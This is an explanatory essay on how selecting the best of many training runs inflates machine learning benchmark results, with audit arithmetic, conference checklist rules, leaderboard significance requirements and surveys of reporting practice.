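> For each method, we chose a configuration from 30 trials on development data, then ran it with 20 fresh seeds (1–20). "Selected" is the test score of the model with the best development score among those 20 runs, and we used that same model for every benchmark. Means and seed-by-seed differences cover all 20 runs of each method. No run failed, and we excluded none.

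The table below uses invented numbers for one benchmark. A table with several benchmarks would repeat the last three columns for each.

| Method | Selected | Mean of 20 runs (standard deviation) | Matched-seed difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.5 | 70.0 (0.5) | |
| New method | 70.9 | 70.3 (0.5) | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) |

If the authors had printed only one number per method, they could have compared the new method's 70.9 with the baseline's average of 70.0 and claimed a gain of 0.9 points. The full table shows that only 0.3 of those points come from the method. The "Selected" column is still useful to anyone who wants to download the finished model.

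When a pool contains several configurations, its overall mean mixes good settings with bad ones, so authors should report the chosen configuration's mean score on fresh seeds and publish the other scores in an appendix or data file.

### An audit from the paper alone

Suppose a paper does claim that gain of 0.9 points, having compared the best of 20 test scores with the baseline's average. A reader can check the claim in four steps:

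1. Write down the selection rule for each side.
2. Find the standard deviation between runs, here 0.5 points. If the main table omits it, an ablation or appendix may contain repeated runs.
3. Find the size of each pool. If the paper gives only its computing costs, dividing the total by the cost of one run gives a rough upper limit.
4. Multiply the standard deviation by the expected-maximum factor for each side, and subtract the baseline's result from the new method's.

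The factor for 20 runs is 1.87, so the new method gains an average of 1.87 × 0.5 = 0.93 points by chance, while the baseline's average gains nothing. If the two methods were equally good, the new one would still appear to lead by slightly more than the paper claims. The new method may still be better, but this comparison provides no evidence of it.

If the baseline's average came from five runs, the false lead would have a standard deviation of about 0.34 points across such comparisons, and it would exceed 1.5 points by chance alone in about one in 20 of them. Selection would be an unlikely explanation for a claimed gain only if the gain were at least that large.

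Choosing the run by its development score instead, if those scores correlated at 0.6 with the test scores, would still have produced a chance gain of 0.56 points, more than half of the claimed gain.

If the paper doesn't give the size of the pool, readers can estimate how many runs it would take for selection alone to produce the reported gain. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a gain of 0.9 points is 1.8 standard deviations, which is the average gain from picking the best of 17 or 18 equally good runs. A gain of 1.5 points, or three standard deviations, would take more than 400 runs. Readers can then judge whether that many runs were feasible. These estimates assume roughly normal, independent scores and don't apply if the pool mixed good and bad configurations.

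Many papers report a single run and no standard deviation. Readers can still check whether the gap between two methods is larger than chance variation in the test set would explain. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) did this for 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a medical imaging conference. The best method typically led the second best by 0.01. The median test set had 500 images in papers that classified images and 62 in papers that outlined structures in them (segmentation).

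A lead of 0.01 in accuracy on 500 images is five images. Suppose only the new model is right on 30 images and only the old model is right on 25. A fair coin tossed 55 times would give at least 30 heads about 30% of the time.

Papers rarely say how often two models agree, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from other medical datasets. They calculated the probability that the leading method was no better than the runner-up. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and it exceeded 30% in 58% and 25% of them, respectively. Establishing a lead of 0.01 in accuracy would take a test set at least eight times the usual size. The results changed little when they assumed more or less agreement between models. But the calculation accounts only for chance in which images were tested, so it leaves out any gain from choosing among runs.

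### Audits that need more than the paper

An audit based on the paper relies on what the authors chose to write. *questionable practices ml*, a catalogue of ways to mislead with benchmark results, includes several that leave no trace in a table. One is the "golden seed", found by training with many seeds. Others are choosing the evaluation software after seeing the scores and putting too little work into the baseline's prompts. To find these, an auditor needs further material:

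| Material | What it can reveal | How someone could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| The score of every reported run | Whether the headline is a mean or a maximum, and how much seeds matter | Leave out bad runs and renumber the rest |
| Complete experiment logs | Discarded runs, unequal tuning, late changes of metric | Run trials on another account or machine |
| A plan registered in advance | Seeds, metrics or benchmarks that changed after the results | Write the plan after unreported pilot runs, or register several plans |
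| A sealed test set | Gains that came from fitting the public questions | Submit many variants, or obtain the questions |
| Independent reruns with new seeds | Scores that depend on lucky seeds | Withhold code or settings, so that a failed rerun proves little |

Complete logs are practical even for large studies. In *rig logs*, honglu2875 published the records of 342 training runs from twelve studies. Each run has a ledger line and a file giving its configuration and final scores. An auditor can count the runs in a log like this and compare their total computing time with what the authors say they used. The comparison works best if the computing records come from the cloud provider or cluster rather than the research team.

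Sealed tests protect the final score, but they don't show how much tuning preceded it. *Show Your Work* notes that public leaderboards limit test evaluations but hide tuning budgets. It also recommends that leaderboards publish validation scores. Otherwise, researchers who reimplement a model have to use a test submission to check whether their version works.

Reruns can be misleading if they reuse the original seed. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, grades each attempt from 0 to 10. When the result depends on chance, an exact reproduction earns a 10 if the agent fixed the seed or averaged several runs, and a 9 if it made a single run without fixing the seed. This grading is sensible for checking whether a reported number is genuine. But a run with the original seed is the weakest of these checks for detecting selection inflation,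 because it repeats any luck in the original result.

Rerunning experiments takes much less work with AI agents. The company Hugging Face organised a 19-day challenge, which ended on August 2, 2026, to reproduce papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants with coding agents examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, fully reproduced results in 266 (12%), and at least one false or contested claim in 23%.

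Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single rerun can't settle a dispute. Some attempts also lacked the original materials or tested a method only at a small scale. Hugging Face (2026) awarded two points for fully reproducing or refuting a claim and one for a toy-scale reproduction. Rewarding full reproduction and full refutation equally gives participants no reason to prefer confirmation, though it doesn't prevent mistakes by the agents or the judge.

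NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) makes the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track of the conference, open to studies that confirm, partly replicate or fail to replicate a published claim.

### What conferences require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. Item 6 covers experimental details, including how authors chose their settings. Under item 7, authors should state which sources of variation their error bars include, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. Under item 8, they should disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments did, for instance on failed experiments.

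Authors can complete all three items without revealing that a score is the best of 20. But the *Responsible NLP Research checklist* from ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for language-processing conferences, requires authors to make clear whether a result is a single run, an average or the maximum across several seeds.

| Fact | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| How authors chose the settings | Yes | Yes, including which data they used |
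| Results of unsuccessful searches | Only their computing cost | Yes |
| Error bars or similar | Yes | Yes |
| Single run, mean or maximum | No | Yes |
| Tuning effort for each baseline | No specific question | No specific question |

NAACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* lists the exact number of training and evaluation runs in a hyperparameter search among the items to report. A completed author checklist in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026) covers the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter, the criterion for choosing among them and the number of runs behind each result. But its answers are only "yes", "partial", "no" or "NA", so readers must still find the numbers in the paper.

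These requirements mostly oblige authors to answer questions, not to run more experiments. Both NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review accept a justified "no", and NeurIPS gives needing too much computation as an example of a good reason to omit error bars. Both also tell reviewers not to penalise authors for being honest about limitations.

The answers vary widely in detail. A plain "yes" would have met the requirement, but *Crossing the Validation Crisis* states that each seed redraws the data, the splits and the training randomness. It also discloses that its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 90.0% of the time in simulations with 50 seeds.

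### What leaderboards require

Some public contests have stricter rules than conferences. Jordan's *modded-nanogpt* is a contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of at most 3.28 in the shortest time on eight H100 processors. Because the loss varies between runs, a method that usually misses the target could reach it in a lucky run.

The rules in *modded nanogpt*, from early 2025, therefore apply the target to the mean loss. Entrants must supply enough run logs to show at p < 0.01 that the mean is at most 3.28. If an entrant's runs average 3.278 with a standard deviation of 0.001, three runs give p = 0.037 in a one-sided t-test, which is too high. Five runs with the same average and standard deviation give p = 0.0055, so the entry qualifies.

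The test assumes that the entrant submits every run. If a method's true average loss is exactly 3.28, an entrant who does so would pass about one time in 100. But an entrant who made 20 runs and submitted the five with the lowest losses would typically get a p-value of about 0.002. Requiring several logs means that an entrant needs more runs to select this way, but it doesn't rule selection out.

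The threshold also doesn't account for failed ideas. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how a student team set a record of 81.2 seconds, an improvement of 0.6 seconds, after dozens of failed experiments. That is a normal way to develop a method, and the record may well be sound. But if entrants tried 50 independent changes that each left the true loss exactly on the boundary, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one passed at p < 0.01. The p-value also applies only to the loss, so it doesn't show that a small speedup is larger than the variation in timing.

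Organisers of similar contests have added other safeguards:

- *record submissions*, the rules for a contest called Parameter Golf, requires entrants to beat the leader by at least 0.005 nats (a unit of loss) and to show at p < 0.01 that the improvement is real. The minimum margin prevents a series of negligible records. Entrants who change only the speed of the software are exempt from the significance test.
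- Prime Intellect describes a separate track of the nanoGPT contest that fixes the model and data and lets entrants change only the optimizer and related settings. Results must clear a statistical noise floor "to prevent seed hacking".
- vineeth98, who runs a small leaderboard for adapting an existing language model, reruns every record three times with fresh seeds on identical hardware before accepting it.

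Only the last rule takes the choice of runs away from the entrant. Three runs give a rough estimate of the average, but the entrant can't drop the bad ones.

### What papers report

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. But none of the survey's seven measures covers seeds, the number of runs or error bars.

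Smaller surveys have measured those practices in particular fields. For *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers read each of 101 randomly sampled papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs.

| Survey | Papers | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christodoulou and colleagues | 126 on classifying medical images, 2023 | A significance test | 13% |
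| Christodoulou and colleagues | 221 on segmenting medical images, 2023 | A significance test | 10% |
| Destefanis and colleagues | 83 with repeated experiments, 2019–2023 | Any measure of spread | 39% |
| Destefanis and colleagues | 46 with significance tests, 2019–2023 | A correction for multiple tests | 61% |
| *Show Your Work* | 50 on language processing, 2018 | The best settings found | 74% |
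| *Show Your Work* | The same 50 | The number of configurations tried | 10% |
| *Show Your Work* | The same 50 | The range of settings searched | 8% |

More than 80% of the medical imaging papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, so most of those claims were made without a significance test. The defect-prediction papers that used significance tests ran a median of 24, enough to make a false positive likely unless the results are corrected for multiple testing.

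The tuning figures are the oldest in the table, and no survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have updated them. In 2018, papers commonly reported the winning settings but not the search that found them, which helps readers rebuild the model but not judge the comparison.

It is unclear how much checklists help. Coakley and colleagues found that sharing was already increasing before conferences introduced checklists. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with open code rose by about 5 percentage points a year both before and after the 2019 checklist. But the share that described their hardware rose by 0.8 points a year before the checklist and 11.7 points a year after. A specific question may therefore lead researchers to report something they usually omit, although other things also changed in those years. A question about the size of the pool might have a similar effect, since few papers seem to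 report it.

### When a model is trained only once

The main objection to all this is cost. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can take months on thousands of processors, and nobody will repeat it 20 times for a benchmark table. Researchers with far smaller budgets raise the same objection. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports single runs because repeated pretraining is "often prohibitively expensive". *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains AI agents to do machine learning research, says that repeating full training runs was not feasible.

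The objection is strong against demands for more training runs but weaker against disclosure, because the pool consists of runs that have already taken place. A developer who trained one large model may still have chosen among many checkpoints, later training recipes, prompts and evaluation settings. Reporting how many there were and how the discarded ones scored takes almost no computation. Companies may have separate, commercial reasons to keep this information private.

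Repeating only the evaluation also takes much less compute than training. Repeated evaluations and an interval over the test questions together cover the uncertainty that matters to users of the finished model, but they don't show whether the same training method would produce an equally good model again.

Smaller training runs can provide some evidence about the spread between seeds. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports the number of seeds for every condition and, for its core experiments, the results for each seed. A larger model, with 490 million parameters, was trained on only two seeds, and the paper appropriately labels those results as descriptive, since two runs give very little information about spread. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the value calculated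 from two runs.

Another option is to run each of many settings once. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* checks whether its trends hold across different numbers of machines, ways of connecting them and model sizes. If a method wins in all of eight independent settings, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.008, even though no setting has an error bar. This result supports the claim that the method usually helps, if the authors fixed the settings in advance and reported all of them. It doesn't show how reliable the gain is in any one setting, such as the largest model.

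Even with all these measures, nobody outside the developer, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows how much a frontier model's scores would change if the developer retrained it with another seed. The spread across seeds may shrink or grow with scale, and experiments on small models can't settle which. If a new frontier model leads an older one by 1 point, repeated evaluation can show that the new model is better on the benchmark, but not whether its training method is better or the run was lucky.
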